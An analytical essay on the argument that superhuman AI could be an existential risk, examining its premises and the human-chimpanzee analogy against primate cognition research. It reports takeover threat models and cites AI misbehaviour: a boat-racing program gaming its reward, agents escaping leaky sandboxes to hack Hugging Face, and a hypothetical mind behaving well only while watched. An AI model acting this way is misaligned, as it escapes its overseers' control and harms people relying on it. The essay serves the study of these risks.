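# The argument that superhuman AI with arbitrary goals could be an existential risk, and the chimpanzee analogy

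## The argument and the terms it uses

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. He imagined a machine far more intelligent than any human that turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Nobody told the machine to harm people, but its goal gives it no reason to spare them, and their bodies and the land they live on contain material it could use for paperclips.

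The paperclip story illustrates how a highly intelligent mind could have a goal that looks worthless to us, and how it could be lethal without malice. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists making paperclips, counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi forever as goals that an artificial mind could have. Bostrom thinks such simple goals would be easier to build in than human-like values, but he adds in a footnote that a pairing of mind and goal can be logically possible without being easy to produce. The story therefore gives no probability that anyone will build such a machine, and it doesn't cover how training shapes the goals of real AI systems.

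The general argument behind it has five premises:

1. People will build AI agents far more intelligent than humans.
2. Those agents could gain control of the future.
3. Their intelligence would not fix their goals.
4. The goals they have may well be at odds with human interests.
5. By pursuing those goals, they would kill or permanently disempower humanity.

Supporters often introduce premise 2 with a comparison to chimpanzees, which are stronger than we are but whose fate depends on us. They say our fate might one day depend on such machines in the same way. Premise 3 relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Premise 5 relies on his instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, including survival and resources.

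Because premise 2 uses "could" and premise 4 uses "may well", the conclusion is that there is a serious risk, and how serious depends on all five premises. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together about 33 per cent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did a calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split a closely related argument into six premises, gave each a rough probability, and arrived at about 5 per cent for a catastrophe by 2070. A year later he raised the figure to more than 10 per cent. He states separately two claims that the five premises here include within other steps: that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems, and that losing power to them would be an existential catastrophe.

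Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic. In *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they say human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the debate, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini find little consensus about the odds and advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that their conclusions are plausible, rather than to prove them.

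### Terms

*Intelligence* here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is close to Bostrom's own wording. Calling an agent intelligent in this sense is not praise, since a burglar who works out when the guards change shift is also showing intelligence. Nor does it imply that the agent is conscious.

A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every cognitive domain that matters. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else is not a superintelligence. A system that outdid the best physicists, generals and negotiators at their own work would be much closer. In the United States the word now also has an unrelated official sense. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead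 of "artificial intelligence". For now the new term covers exactly what the old one did, so a federal document on Super Intelligence may be about ordinary software.

An *agent* is a system that pursues objectives by choosing actions based on a model of the world. Carlsmith's example is a traveller who wants to go to New York and so buys a flight, double-checks when it leaves and wakes up early to pack. Even an accurate pocket calculator is not an agent, because it doesn't choose actions to pursue objectives.

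A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with something else. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filling in a tax return. Few people want to do this for its own sake, but it prevents trouble that would interfere with most other things they want. For the paperclip maximiser, making paperclips is the final goal and acquiring steel is an instrumental one.

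A system is *misaligned* if it has goals that its developers did not intend and that are undesirable from a human point of view. Bales and his co-authors describe a program that learned to play a boat-racing video game by trial and reward. Its designers rewarded it for points, expecting this to teach it to win, but it learned to steer in circles to keep collecting points. A program this simple may not have goals at all, but it shows how much a system's trained behavior can differ from what its designers intended.

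An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith takes his version of this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. A plague that killed half of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. *Disempowerment* is the loss of humanity's ability to determine its own future, and it need not involve any deaths. People might live comfortably while machines made every important decision, with no way for anyone to regain control. Carlsmith wants to avoid disempowerment that artificial systems impose on us after we have lost control of them, but he does not assume that humans should always keep power.

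### Misuse and accidents

AI could do enormous harm even if most of the five premises were false. A terrorist group could use a chatbot to help design a pathogen, in which case the dangerous goal would be the group's own. A self-driving car could also kill a pedestrian because it failed to recognise her, without any goal of causing her death. Bales and his co-authors don't claim that misuse and human error are smaller dangers, but they set them aside to examine risk intrinsic to certain kinds of AI system.

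Carlsmith illustrates the difference with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and hard to contain but is not *trying* to spread. The damage from a melted reactor or a crashed plane is passive in the same way. An agent whose objectives conflicted with ours would have reason to work against the people trying to contain it, and a more capable agent would do so more effectively. Experience with aircraft and reactors may therefore be only a partial guide, since the engineers who made them safe never had to deal with a machine that planned around the safeguards.

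In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, blames bad engineering. According to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he thinks that the agents did what their operators had asked and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold them, were leaky and badly designed. He may well be right about the sandboxes, but the agents also pursued an objective by means that their operators did not want, which is the pattern of the paperclip story on a very small scale. An explanation of the incident therefore has to include both the poor containment and the goal-directed system inside it.

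### Origins

The worry is nearly as old as the computer. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, whose people have destroyed their machines for fear that they would take over.

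In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a still better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and most of the later literature is about that condition.

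Turing and Good said little about what the machines would want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, addressed this in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, where he warned against assuming that machines would have human motives. Bostrom quotes his best-known illustration, a pulp-magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist drew the monster as if it would share human tastes, despite its wholly different evolutionary history. Also in 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would show certain "basic drives" unless their designers explicitly counteracted them.

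Bostrom's 2012 paper put these ideas into the two theses that philosophers still argue over, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought them to a wide audience. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, restated the problem for his own field in *Human Compatible* (2019). He blamed the usual method of giving a machine a fixed objective to optimise, since people cannot write down everything they care about, and he proposed machines that stay uncertain about what humans want. The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) states its conclusion. Both also contributed to the MIRI statement, which is worded more strongly than the five premises. Bensinger and colleagues write that a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals, whereas the wording in premise 4 is "may well".

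Some critics have complained that the argument has changed over time. Carlsmith sees some change, but he thinks the core has stayed the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and might have reason to disempower us if their objectives were problematic. His own version relies less than some earlier ones on an extremely rapid jump in capabilities or on a single actor dominating the world, so an objection to either does not defeat the argument.

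### Will anyone build such agents?

Premise 1 is the condition for the other four, which concern what would follow if people built agents far more intelligent than themselves. One can assess those four while doubting that anyone will build such agents soon. But how much they matter in practice depends on premise 1, which became harder to dismiss in the last months of 2026.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it while working with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification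 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, had given a 10 per cent chance that even one more of the Millennium problems (seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize) would be solved by the end of the year.

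Before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Bostrom had already used it as an example in *Superintelligence*, where he imagined an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. The real proof took far less computing power, but this is little evidence of how a much more capable agent with that one final goal would behave. Yudkowsky compared the news to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is well below weapons grade but still alarming.

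For premise 1, the proof is stronger evidence of intelligence than of agency. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he directed the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the result. But mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft of a rival proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, so the problem may not have been beyond unaided humans.

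Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, was slightly more careful. As Raj reported in *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026), he believes AI no longer lacks the intelligence to greatly surpass people in every field, but still needs specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Wang's employer builds these systems, so he has an interest in being optimistic about them. But Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he also warned that humanity may lose control of AI that improves itself, which would be an odd thing to say just to promote it.

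LeCun remains the most prominent doubter. In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to the Korean report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it replays knowledge people have already accumulated. He added that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. The Riemann proof came six weeks later, but it was in mathematics, which he had already excepted, and he did not change his view. In a reply to Musk, covered in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he pointed out that no car can yet drive itself under all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old.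 Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, objects to the concept of superintelligence itself. In an interview published before the proof, he told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term and does real harm when it dominates public discussion.

LeCun's examples are a good answer to Musk, because a superintelligence must excel in virtually every domain that matters and today's systems plainly do not. They are a weaker answer to premise 1, which is about what people will build. The argument also probably does not need so much breadth. Carlsmith's version requires only systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion, and a system could do that without being able to drive a car. It would be more damaging to the argument if skill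 in mathematics and code did not carry over to such tasks. Understanding AI takes this possibility seriously, with some reason, because a computer can check a proof line by line but there is no comparable check for a military strategy or a negotiation.

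## The human-chimpanzee analogy as an argument

Suppose people do build AI agents that outperform the best humans at science, engineering and strategy. It would not follow automatically that those agents could take control of the future, so premise 2 needs support of its own. Many supporters start from the comparison with chimpanzees, and they use it for three different claims:

- *Dominance*: a much more intelligent species decides the fate of a less intelligent one.
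- *Incomprehension*: people would understand a superintelligence as little as chimpanzees understand people.
- *Leverage*: a modest change in brains produced an enormous change in power, so another change might do the same.

Each claim could be true without the others. A prisoner can understand his guards perfectly and still be in their power. Most people cannot follow research in number theory, but number theorists do not rule them. Only the dominance claim bears directly on premise 2. Incomprehension would make it harder to say in advance what a superintelligence could not do, and leverage would make a large gap in power more plausible.

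### Who uses the analogy, and for what

Bostrom used the analogy to argue for leverage and dominance in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Amara transcript). He showed his audience Kanzi, a bonobo (a close relative of the chimpanzee) who had learned 200 word symbols, and the string theorist Edward Witten. He said their brains are basically the same, though Witten's is a little larger and may have a few tricks in its wiring. He argued that the differences must be fairly minor, because only about 250,000 generations separate humans and bonobos from their last common ancestor and evolution takes a long time to build complicated mechanisms. Yet those differences took us from using broken-off branches as tools to building intercontinental missiles. Bostrom concluded that any further change to the machinery of thought could also have enormous consequences.

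The analogy is a good argument that a small change in a brain can matter enormously, but a weaker one that the next change will, because the change that separates Witten from Kanzi may have been unusually important. Humans also took a long time to become powerful. A commenter on the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes the writer David Chapman as saying that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Bostrom can partly account for this delay, since he calls technology the proximate cause of our success and the brain the ultimate cause.

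Later in the talk, Bostrom said that a chimpanzee is, pound for pound, about twice as strong as a fit man, but that the fate of Kanzi and his kind depends more on what humans do than on what the apes do themselves. Once there is a superintelligence, he said, humanity's fate "may depend" on it.

Yudkowsky makes all three claims in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, had argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He complained that people who believe in one treat intelligence as a superpower that lets its holders shape their environment almost supernaturally. Yudkowsky answered that this is a good description of humans from a chimpanzee's perspective.

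Yudkowsky illustrates incomprehension with an air conditioner. Someone in 1517 who saw the design would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. He thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans is similar but much larger. The example fits only in part, because people in 1517 had brains like ours and a patient teacher could have explained the air conditioner to them, which no one could do for a chimpanzee.

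In his reply, Yudkowsky uses the fossil record to argue for leverage. Hominid brains grew over the last few million years, and he infers from this and from population genetics that each addition to the brain brought a larger benefit than the one before. This long trend is better evidence than a single comparison between two species. But the benefit that drives natural selection is more surviving offspring, and an ape can have more of those without gaining any power over other animals.

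Russell's version of the analogy, which he calls the *gorilla problem*, is almost entirely about dominance. He introduces it in a passage of *Human Compatible* that the AI safety researcher Scott Emmons quotes. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence. He thinks the risks are serious but not insuperable.

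Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) argues that humans have power over nature and other animals because they are intelligent, and that they are going to build machines more intelligent than themselves. Humans will therefore have to find a way to stay in charge, permanently, of things much more powerful than they are. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do, so people have power over gorillas even where they leave the gorillas alone.

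Ord makes the dominance claim in his book *The Precipice* (2020), from which the Nautilus article *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* is extracted. He writes that humanity can choose its future, while chimpanzees, blackbirds and every other species cannot, and that this is a direct result of our unique mental abilities. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls his version the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He says that humans control the world more than any other species does because our intelligence lets us coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. He argues that AI systems will eventually surpass us at the kinds of tasks we rely on to keep that control, and that if they do not want to obey us, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

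Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their 2025 book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. This claim is much stronger than Bostrom's "may depend", and a comparison with chimpanzees could not establish it without substantial further support.

### The dominance argument in steps

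Written out, the dominance argument looks like this:

- Humans largely decide what happens to chimpanzees, and chimpanzees do not decide what happens to humans.
- The main reason is that humans are more intelligent.
- A comparable advantage in intelligence would give AI agents comparable power over humans.
- People will build agents that have such an advantage.
- Those agents could therefore decide what happens to humans.

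The statement about humans and chimpanzees is broadly true. Carlsmith points out that our control over other species has limits, and nobody has rid the world's cities of rats. But chimpanzees are large, few in number and slow to breed, so they get little protection from the limits that protect rats.

It is harder to show that intelligence is the main reason for our advantage over chimpanzees. Bostrom's remark about strength rules out one rival explanation but leaves several others. As Carlsmith says, a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that much of our advantage comes from what people learn from one another.

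"More intelligent" also cannot mean better at every mental task. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless phrase. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than we do, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would therefore not be smarter than chimpanzees, but that would not make chimpanzees any safer from us. Russell's reply works, but it means the comparison must be limited to the abilities that bring power, as in Carlsmith's version.

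The main difficulty is the step from chimpanzees to AI. One could defend it by induction, arguing that more intelligent species generally control less intelligent ones and that AI would continue the pattern. One could also use the human case to explain why intelligence brings power, and argue that the same cause might operate in machines. Or the comparison might only be an illustration that helps people imagine being the weaker party.

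### A sample of one

The argument is weak as an induction. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but, as Carlsmith observes, have never controlled the fate of mice. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that chimpanzees have not reshaped their habitat to suit themselves and share it with lions and leopards, which fairly often kill them. The post's author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the ecosystem, wipes out the less intelligent animals that threaten it, or even lives safely among them.

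More examples of human dominance would not fix the induction, because they would still be a sample of only one dominant species. Humans are also the dominant species in the cases of gorillas, Ord's blackbirds, and the Neanderthals, whom Bostrom mentions when he asks why nobody found the off switch to humanity.

A single case cannot show how power varies with intelligence. If power rose steadily with intelligence, chimpanzees should have at least modest power over mice, but they have almost none. The evidence better fits a threshold below which extra intelligence brings little control and above which it brings a great deal. The forum post takes this view and suggests that there is a qualitative divide between humans and all other animals. Its commenters propose that the divide might lie in passing knowledge down the generations, making weapons better than other animals' teeth and claws, storing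 food, or organising groups too large for everyone to know everyone else.

If there is a threshold, a machine more intelligent than we are might not be to us what we are to chimpanzees, because both it and we would be above the threshold. Vinding (2020) takes this furthest in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, arguing that the difference in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans is in an important sense a step from zero to one, which cannot be repeated. The forum post more cautiously says that a similar divide might exist between us and future AI, but that this is an open question and nobody has given a good reason to be 90 per cent confident of it.

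The threshold objection is serious but less reassuring than it seems. AI agents that could invent, plan and cooperate would already be above the threshold that chimpanzees never crossed. They would not need to cross a second one to be dangerous, because they could be better than us at the same things. The closest comparison might be a conflict between two human states, one far richer and better organised than the other. The stronger state often gets its way, though it seldom has the near-total control that people have over chimpanzees. Premise 2 is only that AI agents *could* gain control, and an advantage like the stronger state's might be enough for that.

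Another commenter on the post doubts that the cleverer side wins even in a direct contest. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the Hawk-Dove game to explain why animals competing for food or mates rarely fight to the death. Hawks fight until they win or get hurt, while Doves back down from Hawks and share with other Doves. If winning the prize gains 2 points and an injury loses 4, the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves. The same game describes two drivers on a collision course, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who has visibly committed to going straight beats a rational opponent, however clever, because swerving is then the opponent's best move.

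The commenter is right that intelligence does not guarantee victory in games like these. But the result depends on a fight harming both sides. A logging company that clears a forest need not bargain with the chimpanzees in it, since they cannot do enough harm to make it stop. The game is therefore reassuring only if humans could still seriously harm a superintelligence, or had something it needed.

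### Explanation, illustration and counterexample

A single case can support a prediction if we know why it turned out as it did. Engineers who understand why one bridge collapsed, for example, have reason to inspect others of the same design. Ngo's second species argument relies on an explanation of this kind. He says that humans are in control because intelligence lets us coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology.

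Ngo's explanation also accounts for cases where a more intelligent species does not control a less intelligent one. Chimpanzees have no complex societies in his sense and no advanced technology, so we should not expect them to control mice or to be safe from leopards. But this explanation makes chimpanzees almost irrelevant to the argument, which then depends on whether AI systems would surpass us at coordination and technology and whether this would be enough to take control from people who already have both. Studying apes can help to show where human power came from, but it provides little evidence about what a machine could do against a human civilisation.

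The analogy has a more modest use as an illustration. Most people have never had to imagine another kind of creature deciding whether their species survives. Russell's comparison with gorillas makes that easy to picture, which may well be why it is so popular, but being easy to picture doesn't make an outcome more probable.

The analogy is strongest as a counterexample. Chollet argued that intelligence does not bring proportional power, since people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that the smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets either, and that the same reasoning applied to them would wrongly imply that no human could walk on the Moon. Chollet also objected that every intelligence depends on its body and surroundings. Yudkowsky answered that this was true of chimpanzees too, and it did not stop humans from becoming much smarter. The sample-of-one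 objection does not apply here, because one example is enough to refute a general rule.

However, refuting an argument that AI is safe does not by itself show that it is dangerous. Chollet could be wrong that the limits of human genius are the limits of intelligence, and superhuman machines might still never gain control.

### Chimpanzees did not design us

Carlsmith calls the argument from human dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight". He raises the example of mice and the limits of human control, but considers another difference more important. Chimpanzees did nothing intentionally to steer the evolutionary process that produced humans, whereas people will be able to control many aspects of how they build new intelligent agents and how much power they give them.

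Supporters of the analogy know about this difference. Russell says the gorillas' ancestors acted "accidentally, to be sure", and a commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) attributes the human lineage to pure chance, while warning that humans might create their own superiors on purpose. In *Human Compatible*, Russell compares the arrival of superintelligent AI with that of a superior alien civilisation and adds that AI, unlike aliens, is something "over which we have some say".

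Designing a more intelligent being protects the designer only to the extent that the design controls the being's goals. If chimpanzees had been able to breed early humans as people bred dogs from wolves, they could have kept the gentle ones, watched how each generation behaved and stopped if they saw something alarming. Had the gentleness lasted as the humans grew more intelligent, chimpanzees might now have devoted and very capable servants. But if it had faded, or if the humans had behaved gently only while they were being watched, the breeding would have made little difference to the outcome.

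One reason to doubt that the human role in designing AI will prevent the danger is that people may choose the wrong goals. This is Russell's objection to fixed objectives. In his 2022 essay, he says that humans put the dangerous objectives into the machine themselves, and he compares them to someone granted three wishes by a genie who always needs the third to undo the first two. The boat-racing program is a small example of choosing the wrong goal.

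The other reason is that developers may choose good goals and fail to instil them. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo writes that human desires are complex and nuanced and that our existing tools for shaping the goals of AI systems are inadequate. Carlsmith says that whether our control over AI design will be good enough to get the outcomes we want is a substantially further question, and he finds the similarities between evolution and modern machine learning "somewhat sobering". Both shape a mind according to the results it produces, and no one writes its goals in directly.

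The reply is right about goals, but it leaves out that developers can also decide which systems to connect to the internet, how long to test them and whether to build them at all. Chimpanzees never had any of these options. These precautions help most while a system is too weak to get around them. If a system could overcome them, safety would again depend mainly on its goals.

The comparison's use of "we" also overstates how much control most people have. A few competing companies train the most capable systems. Someone who works at one of them may have a say in what the next system is like. Nearly everyone else has "some say" only through their influence on those companies, by way of governments, courts or the market. In that respect, their position is closer to the chimpanzees' than Carlsmith's contrast suggests.

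## What separates humans from chimpanzees

The dominance argument assumes that humans control the fate of chimpanzees mainly because humans are more intelligent. A rival explanation is *cumulative culture*, in which people learn most of what they know from other people and each generation improves on some of what it learned. If our power comes mostly from this accumulated knowledge, a machine that was merely cleverer than any one person might not gain the kind of power over us that we have over chimpanzees.

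The evidence suggests that brains and culture were both necessary for humans to become so different from chimpanzees. Chimpanzees do surprisingly well on some tests of individual ability, and people who lack the right culturally inherited knowledge can starve where others live comfortably. But chimpanzees build up very little technology even when they can watch a skilled companion, apparently at least partly because of how their minds work.

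### Brain size

Human brains are roughly three times the size of great apes' brains, according to *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007). This is a bigger difference than Bostrom suggested when he described the physicist Edward Witten's brain as a little larger than that of the bonobo Kanzi. The ratio of neuron counts is similar. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found about 86 billion neurons in the adult human brain, and she estimates about 28 billion for a chimpanzee. These counts give little information about how the cells are connected.

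Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so the extra two-thirds must have brought our ancestors some benefit. Herrmann and her colleagues compared two hypotheses about this benefit. According to the *general intelligence hypothesis*, a bigger brain improves memory, learning, inference and planning alike. According to the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, children develop special skills early for learning from and communicating with other people, and then acquire most of their other abilities from their culture. Young children should be ahead of apes by a similar margin on every kind of task if the first hypothesis is right, but mainly on social tasks if the second is right.

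### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks tested skills for dealing with the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. The other six tested social skills, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests. The table shows the average share of correct responses overall and on a few individual tasks.

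| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Using a stick as a tool | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Locating a reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The results fit the cultural hypothesis much better than the general one. The chimpanzees matched the children on the physical tasks overall and were far better at using the stick, while the children scored about twice as high on the social tasks. However, the children also beat the chimpanzees on the three causality tasks that did not involve a tool. Herrmann and her colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability might therefore be a grasp of hidden causes in general, of which other people's intentions are one kind. That ability would help with engineering as much as with conversation.

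In the Los Angeles Times article *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, the primatologist Frans de Waal objected that only the toddlers were tested by a member of their own species. The article also mentions a study published the same day in which apes and monkeys were good at reading intentions. Herrmann and her colleagues reply that earlier work with these social tasks found no sign that a human partner made a significant difference. The apes were also bolder than the children around unfamiliar people and objects, so shyness can't explain their low scores.

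The battery may not measure general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If monkeys and ravens can do about as well as chimpanzees, these tasks may be too easy or too coarse to reveal large differences, so the tie between chimpanzees and toddlers does not show that they are equally intelligent.

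An adult human would easily beat any chimpanzee on most of the physical tasks, but the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement after toddlerhood comes from teaching and how much from a maturing brain. Wobber (2014) followed development more closely and found that children and apes differ more in how their social skills develop than in how their physical skills do, with some social skills appearing especially early in children. This supports the idea that children start with an advantage in learning from others, but it leaves open what else their brains contribute later.

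### Memory and competition

Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, became famous for apparently having a better memory than university students. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes tests on three mothers and their young, all of whom had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main comparison, Ayumu, his mother Ai and nine students saw five numerals for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, then had to touch the squares in numerical order. The shortest display was too brief for the eyes to explore the screen. The students and Ai did worse as the displays became shorter, and Ai scored below the human average. Ayumu did about as well at 210 milliseconds as at 650.

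But Ayumu had practised, unlike the students. He got about 79 per cent of the shortest displays right. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) found that two people matched him after practising. Cook (2010), working with Margaret Wilson, trained two students who substantially outperformed Ayumu. The original claim had already spread widely, and in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* Collins corrects his own blog post that had repeated it.

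Chimpanzees may still be quicker. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (2023) reports that Ayumu and another chimpanzee responded in about 700 milliseconds, while human adults took between 1,000 and 1,500. But those adults were untrained, as in the 2007 comparison, so Russell's remark that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans has little support. He could still make his point against Kelly by citing strategy games, in which chimpanzees have also done well against humans.

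In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (2014), Martin, Bhui and colleagues had pairs of chimpanzees each press Left or Right on a touchscreen. The Matcher won food if both pressed the same side, and the Mismatcher won if they pressed different sides. Game theory predicts how often each should press Right if both correctly anticipate the other and respond as well as they can, which is called a *Nash equilibrium*.

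The counterintuitive prediction is that a change in the Matcher's rewards should change how the *Mismatcher* plays, while the Matcher should go on pressing each side half the time. Suppose matching on Left earns the Matcher 3 pieces of food and matching on Right earns only 1. If the Mismatcher pressed each side equally often, the Matcher could do best by always pressing Left. The Mismatcher should therefore press Right three-quarters of the time, so that the Matcher's expected reward is the same on either side (¼ × 3 = ¾ × 1).

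The chimpanzees came close to equilibrium play. In three games where Mismatchers in equilibrium would press Right 50, 75 and 80 per cent of the time, chimpanzees in that role pressed it 50, 73 and 79 per cent of the time. In the one game that humans also played, the chimpanzees were on average 2 percentage points from equilibrium and the humans about 13. The chimpanzees had played many more rounds, but they were still closer when the comparison covered only the first 400 rounds.

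Martin and his colleagues are tentative about the idea that chimpanzees are better at such games. Their chimpanzees were mother-offspring pairs playing for food, while the humans were strangers with different incentives. Playing close to equilibrium is also not always the best strategy, because a player who notices that an opponent is predictable can do better by departing from equilibrium to exploit the pattern. Even so, the experiment makes it harder to explain human dominance by saying that humans are generally better at outguessing rivals. The human players could not talk to each other, whereas outside the laboratory people rarely compete with chimpanzees one-on-one and in silence. A company that clears a forest, for example, relies on machines, maps and hundreds of employees.

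### Building on what others know

*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) tested something closer to how people acquire technology. The researchers gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children a puzzle box with three stages, each of which required the one before. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial released the best. The chimpanzees and capuchins could win carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children could win increasingly attractive stickers. Anyone who found a solution could pass it on to the rest of the group.

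After 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and another four had reached the second. In 53 hours, two capuchins reached the second stage and none reached the third. Of 35 children aged three or four, 15 reached the third stage, although they had only two and a half hours. The researchers also trained one female from each of four more chimpanzee groups to solve the whole box, but returning her to her group helped the others very little.

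Dean and her colleagues also recorded 23 cases of a child teaching another, for example by saying which button to push, and 215 of a child giving away a reward. They saw neither among the other animals. Every child who reached the third stage had imitated others, been taught or been given a reward, while seven of the eight who never opened the box had experienced none of these. The researchers checked whether theft, bullying or a lack of interest in better food had held the animals back, and found little evidence that any had.

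Dean and colleagues conclude that teaching, imitation and generosity made the children's progress possible. Much of the evidence is correlational, and a child absorbed in a puzzle may attract more help. But a learner's own talent does not easily explain why *other* children gave instructions or stickers. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner asks whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for candy. She also says the results do not rule out cumulative culture in chimpanzees, though it would have to be extremely rare.

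### Is cumulative culture uniquely human?

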